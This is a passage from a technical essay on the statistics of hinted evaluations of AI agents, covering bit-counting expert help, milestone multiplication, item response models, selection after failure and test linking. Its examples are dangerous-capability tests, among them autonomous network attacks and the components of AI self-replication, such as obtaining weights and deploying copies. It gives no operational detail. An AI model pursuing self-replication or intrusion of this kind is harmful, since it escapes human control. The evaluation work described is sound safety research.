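In the expert method, the model writes N possible next messages, called continuations, each time the agent has to act. The evaluator ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each, and an expert picks the first one that looks likely to make progress. Picking the continuation ranked i counts as log2(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so the first counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.58, the third as 3.58 and the tenth as 6.78. Each system gets as much help as it needs and the evaluator records the amount, whereas written hints at fixed levels give every system the same help.

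The formula comes from information theory, in which it takes −log2(p) bits to pick out an item that has probability p. Setting this equal to log2(i(i + 1)) gives

p = 1 / (i(i + 1))

The method thus gives the first continuation a probability of 1/2 of being the one the expert takes, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. These probabilities sum to 1 over an endless list, because each is the difference between two simple fractions:

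1 / (i(i + 1)) = 1/i − 1/(i + 1)

The first N terms sum to 1 − 1/(N + 1), because each subtracted fraction cancels with the next one added. This sum approaches 1 as N grows. Højmark and colleagues consider the choice reasonable because the probability falls as i increases, but items far down the list get more than they would if it halved at each place. The tenth continuation gets 1/110, compared with 1/1,024 under halving.

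Bits add up over a task, and the corresponding probabilities multiply. If the expert takes the first, third and first continuations at three steps, the help comes to 5.58 bits and the estimated chance of unaided success is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 = 1/48, or about 2%.

In the experiment, an expert guided three attempts at each task, choosing among 16 continuations at every step. The researchers left failed attempts out of the average because a failure would count as an infinite number of bits. Leaving them out should have raised the estimates, but they were still too low on every task and nearly unrelated to actual success rates. GPT-3.5 solved "double then double" in 96% of attempts and "agent script" in 3%, but the method's estimates were 0.4% and 0.8%.

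The problem is that every step counts as at least 1 bit, however easy it is. In the task "double then double", the model submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on for eight milestones. Even at the minimum of 1 bit each, the eight steps add up to 8 bits, which corresponds to a success probability of 1 in 256, or 0.4%.

Højmark and colleagues explain the error with importance sampling, a technique for estimating the chance of a rare event. The evaluator draws samples from an altered process in which the event is common, then weights each sample by its probability under the original process divided by its probability under the altered one. At a step where almost any continuation would work, the expert's choice hardly changes anything, so the weight should be close to 1, but the bit formula never gives a weight above 1/2.

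They also argue that no formula could turn a task's total bits into its success rate. Suppose an agent solves an easy 2-bit task 90% of the time and a hard 7-bit task 1% of the time. Adding five trivial steps to the easy task, such as printing "hello world", raises its total to 7 bits but leaves its success rate near 90%. The formula would then have to give both 90% and 1% for 7 bits. Different probabilities for the list positions might reduce the problem, but they don't think this would remove it.

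When the expert takes the first of 16 continuations, the bit count doesn't show whether the other 15 would have worked. The critics propose replacing it with the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the expert counts how many continuations make progress, which gives a success rate for that step, and then continues from the best one. The evaluator combines the step rates much as in the milestone method. The result was closer to the real success rate than the bit count was on nine of the ten tasks, including double then double, where it gave 98%. On the tenth, agent script, both methods gave 0.8%. The new method still gave only 24% for freon volume, which GPT-4o solved in 91% of attempts when only the final answer counted. Multiplying over messages treats one bad message as the end of the attempt, although agents can often recover. Always continuing from the best message may also make later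 steps easier than they would be for the agent alone. The method also requires the expert to judge every continuation at every step.

Højmark and colleagues recommend drawing on methods that engineers and physicists already use for rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses one of these, adaptive multilevel splitting. The method starts with many samples and scores how close each comes to the event. It then discards those below a threshold, replaces them with altered copies of the survivors, and repeats this with higher thresholds. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a related technique, subset simulation, to unusually severe responses to prompts. Both techniques use the same arithmetic as milestones, but their intermediate states come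 from the sampling process instead of a human solution. To use either on an agentic task, an evaluator would need a good score for unfinished attempts and a way to copy the state of every machine involved.

### Step-by-step evidence since 2025

Several later evaluations have scored whole attempts, or scored components separately without multiplying the results. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a later family of models, describes running Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 times on each of 11 challenges that test whether a model understands its own situation. The model failed all 50 attempts on eight of them. By the Bayesian calculation used for "Implement paper", 50 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 7%. This is a much weaker claim than 1 in 2,700, but it doesn't depend on milestones.

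AISI's *RepliBench* divides self-replication into component tasks, including obtaining a model's weights and deploying copies on new machines. The institute argues that a model that can't do all of them probably can't replicate by itself, but does not claim that a model that can do them all would succeed from start to finish. This argument doesn't require multiplying the components' success probabilities, but it could still be wrong because a model might find a way around a component it can't do.

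Evaluators don't need to estimate success rates for the long attacks that some agents now finish unaided. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, scored continuous runs on The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step company network attack, by the share of steps completed. AISI reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. Over so many steps, small errors in the success rate for each milestone would greatly change an estimate made by multiplying them. An agent with a 98% chance at each step would finish 52% of the time, but if prepared starting states lowered each chance to 95%, the estimate would drop to 19%.

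The step-by-step approach does suit tasks that, unlike breaking into a network, have one correct move at a time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Because the instructions fix the strategy, the correct state before every move is known in advance, and testing a random sample of moves gives the success rate per step.

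Evaluators can also measure each step's success rate within full attempts. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the agent has to find a value on one of several network services, carry out eight other actions and then use the value. In 87 attempts with an uninformative extra message, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value 57 times and went on to finish 56 times. Multiplying the step rates, 57/87 and 56/57, gives exactly the real success rate of 56/87, because every attempt started from the beginning. However, this method yields few observations of late steps when agents seldom reach them.

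### Ordered steps in an item response model

Item response theory has a model for tasks of this shape. Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, illustrates it with the problem (√49 − 9)³, in which a student has to take the root, then subtract, then cube. In his sequential model each step has its own difficulty, δ (delta), and the Rasch formula gives the chance of passing a step for a test-taker who has passed all the earlier ones:

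P(pass step r | passed step r − 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δr)))

A later step may be easier than an earlier one, as subtracting 9 from 7 is easier than finding the square root of 49. *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (2019) defines the chance of stopping at a given level as the chance of passing that many steps and then failing the next. If an agent's chances of passing three successive steps are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, its chance of stopping after the first milestone is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

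If that agent has an ability of 0, the three step difficulties are 0, 0.41 and 0. The model then predicts how well weaker and stronger agents would do.

| Ability | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 20% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 73% | 34% |

From the weakest agent to the strongest, ability rises by 2 logits, but the log-odds of finishing the whole task rise by about 3.6. A chain of steps therefore behaves like a single task with high discrimination. If an analyst records only whole-task success and fits a Rasch model to tasks with different numbers of steps, the assumption of equal discrimination will be wrong even if every step follows the Rasch formula.

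An agent that fails at the second milestone contributes a pass for the first, a failure for the second and no result for the third. Recording the third as a failure would make that milestone look too hard. Starting agents from a prepared state, with the earlier milestones already completed, can supply the missing results, but that state may be easier or harder to work from than one the agent reached itself. The analyst should include a separate term in the formula for this difference, and can estimate it only if some systems attempt the same milestone from both kinds of start.

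Tutz compares the sequential model with two others for ordered results. The graded response model applies the Rasch formula to the chance of reaching at least a given level, so higher levels must always be harder. It could suit a score for how far an attempt got, such as ExploitBench's graded levels of exploitation, but it doesn't directly use step success rates. The partial credit model compares neighbouring final levels, for example the chance of stopping at level 2 rather than level 1, given that the agent stops at one of them. Attempts from a prepared state don't measure this chance, because an agent that passes the next milestone might continue to a higher level.

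The sequential model assumes that an AI model has the same ability at every step, and results from Shao and colleagues cast some doubt on this. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed before it found the value. A message explaining which services used which protocol raised its rate of finding the value from 65.5% to 95.4%, or about 2.4 logits on that step. The same message had the opposite effect on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, and a substantial share of that model's failures came after it had found the value. One ability per AI model and one difficulty per step can't easily explain why the bottleneck differs between the two models.

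### What bits would need

Converting bits to logits would be simple if B bits stood for a success probability of 2^−B. The log-odds would then be −ln(2^B − 1), which is 0 for 1 bit and −2.4 for 3.58 bits. But B is the number of bits counted for specifying a place on a list, and nobody has observed a corresponding success rate. An evaluator would first have to make the number of bits counted for a step depend on how many of the continuations would have worked, so that a trivial step adds almost none. The evaluator would also have to define the size of a step, since the present formula adds at least one bit when an agent spreads one action over two messages.

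Evaluators would then need to calibrate the conversion on tasks that systems sometimes solve alone. As with written hints, they would compare runs with and without the help and check whether each additional bit goes with the same drop in the log-odds of unaided success across tasks, systems and experts. Højmark and colleagues' ten tasks are a small trial of this kind, and the existing bits failed it. If the expert already counts the useful continuations at each step, the analyst could put those counts directly into a sequential model without using bits, provided that what the expert judges to be progress usually leads to success.

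## Models that treat a hint as a change in difficulty

The simplest way to put a hint into the Rasch formula is to let it lower the task's difficulty by a fixed number of logits, h:

P = σ(θ − b + h)

Here σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and b is the task's difficulty without hints. A system with an ability of 0 succeeds in σ(−2), or 11.9%, of its unaided attempts at a task with a difficulty of 2. A hint worth 1.5 logits lowers the difficulty to 0.5 and raises the success rate to σ(−0.5), or 37.8%.

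On a task of difficulty 0, the same hint would add 32 percentage points (50% to 82%), but on a task of difficulty 5 it would add only about 2 (0.7% to 2.9%). A small gain in points on a very hard task therefore does not mean the hint was weak.

### One shift for each hint level

This formula is a close relative of the linear logistic test model, which Fischer developed from the idea that an item is hard because of the mental operations it requires. *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model* writes the difficulty of an item as a weighted sum:

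b = q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + … + c

Each η (eta) is the difficulty of one operation, each q is the weight of that operation in the item, and c is a constant that fixes the zero point. If an item needs two operations with difficulties of 0.5 and 1.2, its difficulty is 1.7 plus the constant. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces explanatory item response theory, in which features of the items explain their difficulties, back to Fischer's work of 1973. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents, predicting a task's difficulty from features such as the state of the code repository and the tests a solution must pass.

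The shift model gives each task its own difficulty and adds one shift for each hint level other than the baseline. With 40 tasks at three levels, estimating every combination separately would take 120 difficulties. The shift model takes only 42 numbers (40 task difficulties and two shifts) because it assumes that a given hint level changes difficulty by the same amount for every task and every system.

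To estimate a single shift, the analyst needs paired runs of each task, with and without the hint. Paired runs share the task's quirks, so the analyst should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks instead of single attempts. Ahmed and Khalil did this for GPT-6.1 Sol by resampling the five versions of their simulated city, keeping each version's three rounds together. The hint added 8.5 lamps per trial (95% interval 6.9 to 10.1).

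*RangeFactory* (2026) provides a good test of the constant shift. It describes RangeBench, a set of 1,148 automatically built cyber ranges in which an agent must break into three machines in a row. Four AI systems attempted every range once at each of three hint levels. At L0 they got the entry address and the objective, L1 added the network layout, and L2 added the target services, their publicly known vulnerabilities and the required credentials. The last two columns of the table show the published success rates converted to logits.

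| System | L0 | L1 | L2 | Shift, L0 to L1 | Shift, L0 to L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% | 0.32 | 1.93 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% | 0.41 | 1.86 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% | 0.41 | 1.87 |

The full set of hints raised Kimi-K3's success rate by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.6-Luna's by 19. In logits, all four systems gained almost the same amount, though chance alone could move each gain by 0.2 or 0.3 logits. An evaluator who had only a hinted score for Luna (23.5%) could subtract the other three systems' average gain in logits and estimate an unaided success rate of 4.6%. The actual rate was 4.5%.

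RangeBench is a favourable case, though, because hints are more likely to have a uniform effect on similar tasks than on a mixed collection. All its attacks have three steps and come from the same automated process, and its 1,148 ranges contain only 287 different attack chains, each placed in four networks.

Network size could be a second feature in the sum. At L2, going from about 7 visible machines to about 50 lowered the four systems' success rates by 0.42 to 0.54 logits. Under the linear logistic test model, an evaluator could add this effect to that of the hints and predict the score for a large network without hints. *RangeFactory* reports the effect of network size only at L2, so readers can't check from its published figures whether the two effects are additive.

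### Why averages understate the shift

In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues found that giving GPT-5.5 the most hints raised its score from 16.1% to 33.0% on web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on network tasks. Converted in the same way, these gains are 0.94 logits and 0.62 logits.

These figures come from averages over tasks of unequal difficulty, which makes a hint look weaker than it is on a single task. Suppose a system has an ability of 0, half of its tasks have a difficulty of 0 and half a difficulty of 4, and a hint lowers the difficulty of each task by 1.5 logits.

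| Tasks | Without hint | With hint | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0 | 50.0% | 81.8% | 1.50 |
| Difficulty 4 | 1.8% | 7.6% | 1.50 |
| Average of both | 25.9% | 44.7% | 0.84 |

An analyst who converted only the average success rates to logits would estimate the hint's effect at 0.84 logits, little more than half its true value of 1.5. Half of the tasks are so hard that the hint produces few extra successes on them. If every task instead had the average unhinted success rate of 25.9%, the same hint would raise success to 61%.

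If task difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s logits, the shift in the averages is roughly h / √(1 + 0.35s²). With s = 2, GPT-5.5's shift of 0.94 on the web tasks would correspond to about 1.5 logits on a single task, and its shift of 0.62 on the network tasks to about 1.0. But the two sets of tasks may differ in their spread, so we can't conclude from the higher web figure that the web hints helped more. Fitting the formula to results for individual tasks avoids this problem.

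The shifts in the RangeBench table are too low for the same reason. Comparing them between systems is still reasonable because all four attempted the same ranges, so the averaging should shrink their shifts by about the same factor.

### A shift for each task

A hint that names the vulnerable page may be worth a lot on a large website and almost nothing on a small one. The analyst can allow for this by giving each task i its own shift:

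P = σ(θ − bᵢ + hᵢ)

Each task then needs many attempts both with and without the hint, which is expensive. If a system succeeds in 12% of unaided attempts and 38% of hinted ones, ten attempts of each kind give a shift of 1.5 logits with a standard error of about 1.2. A hundred of each reduce the standard error to about 0.4. If no system solves a task unaided, only the difficulty of the hinted version can be estimated from the data, so the task's shift has to be estimated from other tasks.

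A less demanding compromise is to estimate the average shift together with its spread across tasks. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* shows why the spread matters. It compares a model in which five features fully determine a puzzle's difficulty with one in which each puzzle can also deviate from the difficulty its features predict. Allowing deviations improved the fit greatly, and their standard deviation was about 1 logit. The simpler model had also greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The estimated effect of one feature was nearly the same in both models, at 0.35 and 0.37, but its standard error rose from 0.07 to 0.58 once deviations were allowed, so the effect could easily be zero. An analyst who assumes a single shift when hints help more on some tasks than on others risks understating uncertainty in the same way.

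The simpler model can still be useful when a statistical test rejects it. *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task* reports a test statistic of 54 for the linear logistic test model, well above the 11 needed to reject it. Yet the model's predicted difficulties had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a Rasch model that estimated each item separately. For an evaluator, the size of the errors in predicted success rates matters more than whether a large sample can detect them.

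Evidence from language models also suggests that the shift varies between tasks. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes a training method that keeps mathematics problems at a suitable difficulty by giving the model the opening part of a written solution as a hint. Its formula lowers a problem's difficulty in proportion to the share of the solution shown. The researchers tested this on 100 problems, with 100 answers at each hint length. The formula could fit every curve they observed, but only with separate parameters for each problem.

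Accuracy typically stayed near zero until the hint revealed the critical steps, then rose quickly and levelled off. The starting point and steepness of the rise depended on the problem, so revealing 30% of a solution might not help on one problem but nearly solve another.

### A hint that also changes discrimination

A hint could also change how sharply a task separates strong systems from weak ones. The formula then needs a second discrimination, a′, for the hinted version:

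P = σ(a′(θ − b + h))

Estimating a′ requires systems of widely different ability, because a slope shows up only across a range.

*Measuring student learning with item response theory* (Lee, Palazzo and colleagues, 2008) tests this approach directly, using data from 142 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked through 58 physics questions in an online homework tutor. Students could try again after a wrong answer. The tutor gave useful feedback on about half of the wrong answers and offered hints and simpler subtasks on request. The researchers fitted a 2PL model to students' first answers made without hints. They then held the estimated skills and difficulties fixed and looked for the shift that best explained students' answers after each kind of help.

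The table gives shifts in standard deviations of student skill. A misfit of about 1 is what chance alone would produce.

| Before answering, the student had | Original discrimination | New discrimination | Shift | Misfit, original discrimination | Misfit, new discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and got no useful help | 0.81 | 0.66 | −1.02 | 4.79 | 0.96 |
| Failed and got useful feedback only | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 2.94 | 0.44 |
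| Failed and used hints or subtasks | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 4.66 | 0.95 |
| Used hints or subtasks before any answer | 0.95 | 0.49 | 1.87 | 5.13 | 0.96 |

A model in which hints changed only the difficulty fitted none of the four groups, but one that also let discrimination change fitted all four. Among students who used hints after a wrong answer, discrimination fell by half, from 1.02 to 0.51. For a student 2 standard deviations below a question's difficulty, the chance of answering correctly rose from 12% at first to 33% after failing and using hints. For a student 2 standard deviations above it, the chance fell from 88% to 79%.

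Lee and colleagues suggest that discrimination fell because the feedback depended on the student's error and so helped some students more than others. This is another case of the averaging effect, in which combining people who benefit by different amounts flattens the overall curve, even if each person's own curve is as steep as before.

A hint can also make an agentic task discriminate less between weak and strong systems by removing a step. Suppose a task consists of finding a page and then exploiting it, and a hint removes the search. A weak system with a 10% chance of success at each step goes from 1% to 10%, a gain of 2.4 logits. A strong system with a 90% chance at each step goes from 81% to 90%, a gain of only 0.7 logits, so the gap between the two systems narrows.

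The RangeBench results show no such flattening. Without hints, Kimi-K3 led GPT-5.6-Luna by 1.35 logits, and with the full set of hints it led by 1.41. If the hints had halved discrimination, the lead would have fallen to about 0.7. The L2 hints identified what to attack, but the agents still had to carry out all three break-ins. Four systems are too few to establish whether other kinds of hint reduce discrimination.

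### A shift that differs between systems

The most troublesome possibility for an evaluator is that a hint helps some systems more than others for reasons unrelated to their general ability. The shift then needs a label s for the system:

P = σ(θₛ − b + hₛ)

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested six agents on household tasks from the same 116 starting points. A one-sentence hint to consider dependencies among the task's requirements changed success by between −2.8% and +5.2%, depending on the agent. Adding an example, in which a mug has to be heated before it goes on the table, raised one agent's success rate from 41.7% to 58.3% and hardly affected another's. The best agent dropped from 89.7% to 85.3%. That is a difference of only five cases and could be chance, but the results as a whole don't look like a single shift shared by all six agents.

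A more specific hint doesn't always help more. *Sanzaru* (2026) sets puzzles for teams of agents, some of which can't see, hear or speak, and its three levels of hint range from abstract principles to a prescribed procedure with named roles. GPT-5.6-Luna did no better with any level of hint than with none. The shift in difficulty was therefore about zero for each level on these puzzles, although the same system gained 1.87 logits from the hints in RangeBench.

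The evidence from AgentCyberRange is less clear. On web tasks, the shift from no hints to the most hints ranged from 0.57 logits for Qwen 3.7 Max to 1.28 for Kimi 2.6. But Kimi had only about ten successes in 330 chances without hints, so random variation could explain the difference between the two systems.

If shifts differ between systems, an evaluator has to test each system with and without hints to learn that system's shift. For a new system with only hinted results, the evaluator can at best use the shifts of earlier systems and report a range. Suppose those shifts average 1.5 logits with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the new system solves half of a set of equally hard hinted tasks. Its unaided success rate would be about 18%, but anything from 8% to 37% would be plausible. Testing more tasks with the hint can't narrow this range much, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing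 the system's shift.

### Hints given only after failure

Saving hints for the tasks an agent has failed can bias the estimate of how much the hints help, although it seems to save effort. Failed tasks are a selected group, and the top row of the table above shows the effect of similar selection in students. When these students answered a second time without useful help, they performed as if their skill had fallen by 1.02 standard deviations. Lee and colleagues see no reason to think that a wrong answer makes anyone less skilful. They call the effect "item-wrong bias" and explain that every question is unusually hard for some students, who are overrepresented among those who get it wrong.

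The same thing can happen with an AI system. Suppose a system has an ability of 0 and its tasks have a general difficulty of 0. Half of the tasks involve software it knows well, which makes them 2 logits easier, and the other half involve software it knows poorly, which makes them 2 logits harder. The system solves 50% of all tasks on the first attempt, but 88% of its failures are on the unfamiliar software. If the evaluator reran the failed tasks from the beginning, the system would solve 21% of them without a hint and 45% with a hint worth 1.5 logits.

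The right comparison for this 45% is the 21% success rate from unhinted reruns. The difference is 1.1 logits, which is below 1.5 only because the rates are averaged over tasks of unequal difficulty. Comparing the 45% with the 0% recorded on the same tasks would attribute every success to the hint, although nearly half would have come from trying again without it. Comparing it with the 50% that the system's ability predicts would make a useful hint look slightly harmful.

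Lee and colleagues recognise that their estimate of 0.62 for hints after a wrong answer is probably too low for this reason. Compared with the students who tried again without help, the gain is 1.64 standard deviations. But students chose whether to open the hints, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by running hinted attempts on every task, including those the agent solved without a hint, as AgentCyberRange and RangeBench do. If that costs too much, they can choose the tasks for hinted attempts at random before seeing any results. Evaluators who have hinted results only for failed tasks can rerun those tasks without the hint.

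A different solution is to analyse the whole sequence of attempts as one result. *Measurement of Ability in Adaptive Learning and Assessment Systems* (Bolsinova, Deonovic and colleagues, 2022) points out that when a hint automatically follows a wrong answer, receiving the hint adds no information beyond that answer. It recommends recording an ordered outcome: correct at once, correct after the hint, or never correct.

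### Scoring by the fewest hints needed

Psychologists have collected ordered outcomes of this kind for decades, using a method called dynamic assessment. *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items* traces the method largely to Lev Vygotsky, who distinguished between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help from someone more capable. In the 1980s, Brown, Ferrara and Campione turned this distinction into a test with graded hints. A child who failed a task got increasingly concrete hints, one at a time, until the child solved it.

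*IRT-based adaptive hints to scaffold learning in programming* (Ueno and Miyazawa, 2018) recounts that children who needed the fewest hints tended to learn the most afterwards. But the number of hints was a poor measure of ability because it depended heavily on how hard the tasks were.

To separate the two, they built an item response model for graded hints. They had 156 first-year students at a technical college work out the final values of variables in short computer programs. Six of the seven tasks had four hints, and one had three. The first hint explained a piece of the programming language, later hints worked through the program line by line, and the fourth contained the answer.

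They used the graded response model, which in the form that reproduces their published predictions is:

P(solved with at most k hints) = σ(1.7a(θ − bₖ))

Each task has one discrimination, a, and a separate difficulty, bₖ, for each number of hints. The chance of needing exactly two hints is the chance of solving the task with at most two minus the chance of solving it with at most one. The figures below are for an average student on the second task, which had a discrimination of 0.45.

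| Hints | Difficulty | Chance of having solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.54 | 13% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 38% |
| 3 | −0.16 | 53% |
| 4 | −1.62 | 78% |

A hint's value is the drop in difficulty from one row to the next, so this model has a separate shift for each hint on each task. The first hint lowered the difficulty by 1.41 on this task but by only 0.24 on the seventh. Counting hints is therefore misleading. Solving the second task with one hint (1.13) takes more ability than solving the seventh with none (−0.04), but a count favours the student who solved the seventh.

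Ueno and Miyazawa compared the reliability of the two scores by calculating each from tasks 1 to 4 and again from tasks 4 to 7. The correlation between the two halves was 0.862 for estimated ability and 0.662 for the average number of hints. Task 4 is in both halves, which probably raises both correlations but doesn't obviously favour either score.

An evaluator could test an AI agent with the same procedure and score it by the fewest hints it needed. Since the model describes the sequence from the first attempt onwards, it accounts for the fact that only agents that fail get a hint. But each hint comes with another attempt, so the model's estimate of the hint's effect includes the effect of the extra attempt. If an agent succeeds in 12% of unaided attempts and 38% of attempts with one hint, and its attempts are independent, it has a 45% chance of solving the task by the end of the second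 attempt. The hint then appears to lower the difficulty by 1.8 logits instead of 1.5. To measure the effect of the hint alone, the evaluator also has to allow two attempts without it.

The model can also be used to choose which hint to give next. In a second experiment, with 93 students, Ueno and Miyazawa picked the hint that brought a student's predicted chance of success closest to a target. The students learned most with a target of 50%. A 50% chance of success is also best for measurement, because under the Rasch model an attempt gives the most information about ability when success and failure are equally likely. An evaluator with a tight budget therefore learns most about an agent's ability by using the hint level that brings its chance of success near 50%.

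### Hints taken by choice

When test-takers choose whether to take a hint, their choice adds information and also a new source of error. Bolsinova and colleagues analysed data from the language-learning service Duolingo, where learners translating a sentence could hover over a word to see its translation. Their main data set covered 99 sentences and 3,845 Portuguese speakers learning English.

The model that best predicted held-out data gave full credit for a correct answer without a hint, partial credit for a correct answer with one, and none for a wrong answer. It also needed a second number for each learner, measuring their tendency to use hints. This tendency was almost uncorrelated with ability (0.13) and varied much more between learners than ability did. The common rule of treating every hinted answer as a failure therefore penalises learners who simply like hints.

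Another of their models gave each learner separate abilities with and without hints. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.69, so they were strongly related but not identical. The slope linking ability to success was also about a third as steep with hints as without (0.23 against 0.68 on average). Duolingo's hints supplied the meanings of words, so it makes sense that hinted answers were weaker evidence of who knew the language.

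*Contextual factors affecting hint utility* cites research in which the students who most needed help often failed to ask for it, while some others used hints only to get the answer. An evaluation that lets agents request hints could have a similar problem. An agent that asks at the first obstacle and one that keeps trying until its budget runs out might have the same ability but very different hinted scores. Giving every agent the hint at the start removes this difference.

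### From students to AI systems

Selection after failure should affect AI systems as it does students, since it requires only that a test-taker finds some tasks harder than its general ability would predict. The size of the effect may be quite different, though. Lee and colleagues measured it with one course and one tutor, so their figure of 1.02 standard deviations can't be used to estimate how far an agent's success rate falls on cyber tasks it has already failed.

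Students are harder to test than AI systems because they remember earlier questions and hints. A student who has seen a hint can't then be tested as if they hadn't, and students also improve over the course of a test. *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning* adds terms to the linear logistic test model for this improvement. These terms aren't needed for an agent that starts each attempt with no record of earlier ones. An evaluator can run that agent a hundred times with the hint and a hundred times without, in any order, and so tell bad luck from a lasting weakness on that task. Most of this advantage disappears if the agent keeps notes between attempts or gets the hint partway through a run.

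The largest gain that Lee and colleagues found, 1.87 standard deviations, is a poor guide for AI evaluations. It came from students who opened the hints before answering, even though this lowered their score somewhat. The researchers suggest that these students recognised they needed help and kept using the hints until they were fairly sure of the answer. An agent that finds a hint in its instructions hasn't made that judgement.

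AI systems could well differ more from one another than students on one course do. A hint that names a public vulnerability may help one system recall a working attack from its training data, but give only a name to a system that never saw the attack. *RangeFactory* acknowledges that such familiarity may have contributed to the gains at L2. The value of a hint can also change between generations of a model, as when the same message helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and hindered Gemini 3.7 Flash. An evaluator who relies on a shift measured on earlier systems should therefore check it on some tasks that the new system can solve unaided.

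## Linking hinted and unhinted tests

Two evaluators can measure the same hint and report different numbers of logits, because every analysis under the 2PL model fixes its own zero point and unit. In testing, linking means putting results from different tests on one scale. Equating, the strictest kind of linking, makes the scores from two tests interchangeable. The US National Research Council gives the SAT as an example, where a score of 600 means much the same whichever form a student took.

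### Who takes which test

Two tests can be linked only if they have something in common. The council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter of its report *Uncommon Measures*, describes three ways to provide this common element.

In the single-group design, the same people take both tests, so any difference in average score comes from the tests. But people change between the tests. They may be tired by the second one, or the first may have given away some of the answers to the second.

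In the equivalent-groups design, each person takes only one test, and the organisers usually assign the tests at random. If the two groups take their tests at different times, it is harder to be sure that the groups are equally able.

The anchor design works with groups that differ in ability. One group takes tests A and C, the other takes B and C, and the results on C show how far apart the groups are. The analyst can then attribute the rest of the difference between scores on A and B to the tests. C has to cover the same content as A and B, but it is usually shorter and therefore less reliable.

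Evaluators can rarely form equivalent groups of AI systems, because they have a few dozen systems at most and these differ too much for two random halves to match. Randomising the tasks instead, with hints on half of them, can introduce a large error. If task difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits, the average difficulties of two random sets of 40 tasks will typically differ by about 0.45 logits by chance, while the hint itself may lower a task's difficulty by 1.5 logits. Running every task both with and without hints removes this error.

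Some pairs of tests share neither people nor questions. Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková (2026), in *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating*, study such exams, for which analysts use background facts such as school grades to adjust for differences between the groups of students. The adjustment works only if students with the same background would do equally well on a given test regardless of their group. For AI systems, the closest equivalent to a school grade is a score on a general benchmark. Adjusting by that score is a last resort, because two systems with the same score can differ a lot in cyber skill, since developers may train one of them heavily on security work.

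### Converting one scale into another

If two scales measure the same ability, a straight line converts one into the other:

θ(A) = kθ(B) + c

The analyst converts task difficulties in the same way and divides each discrimination by k, which leaves every predicted chance of success unchanged. *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* derives this linear form from the fact that response data alone can't uniquely determine the model's parameters.

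Mean-sigma linking finds k and c from the averages and standard deviations of the anchors' difficulties:

k = SD(A) / SD(B)

c = mean(A) − k × mean(B)

Suppose three anchor tasks appear in both tests.

| Anchor | Difficulty on scale A | Difficulty on scale B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Mean | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Here k = 1/1.2 = 0.833 and c = 0 − 0.833 × 0.7 = −0.583. A system with an ability of 1.5 on scale B therefore has an ability of 0.833 × 1.5 − 0.583 = 0.67 on scale A.

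A hint's effect is the difference between two difficulties, so c cancels out and only k is needed to convert it. A hint worth 1.5 on scale B is worth 1.25 on scale A. Under the Rasch model, k is fixed at 1, so only c has to be estimated. The ability of 1.5 would then become 0.8, and the converted difficulties of anchors 1 and 3 would each be off by 0.2.

Mean-sigma linking is sensitive to errors in single anchors. If the analyst had estimated anchor 3 at 2.5 on scale B instead of 1.9, k would fall to 0.66 and the ability of 1.5 would convert to 0.40 instead of 0.67. Errors of this size are likely on very hard tasks, where the difficulty estimate is based on a few successes.

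Different combinations of difficulty (b) and discrimination (a) can also produce similar success rates. For systems with abilities between −1 and 1, a task with b = 4 and a = 0.5 has success rates from 7.6% to 18.2%. With b = 3.4 and a = 0.6, the rates run from 6.7% to 19.2%. Few data sets could be used to distinguish these two combinations, but mean-sigma linking would treat their difficulties as differing by 0.6.

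Characteristic-curve methods avoid this problem by comparing predicted success rates instead of difficulties. Haebara's method looks for the k and c that make each anchor's two curves as similar as possible, by minimising

Σᵢ ∫ (Pᵢ(A) − Pᵢ(B))² w(θ) dθ

where Pᵢ(A) and Pᵢ(B) are the chances of solving anchor i according to the two analyses, after conversion, and w(θ) is the weight given to each ability. Stocking and Lord's method first adds the anchors' curves together and then compares the totals:

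∫ (Σᵢ Pᵢ(A) − Σᵢ Pᵢ(B))² w(θ) dθ

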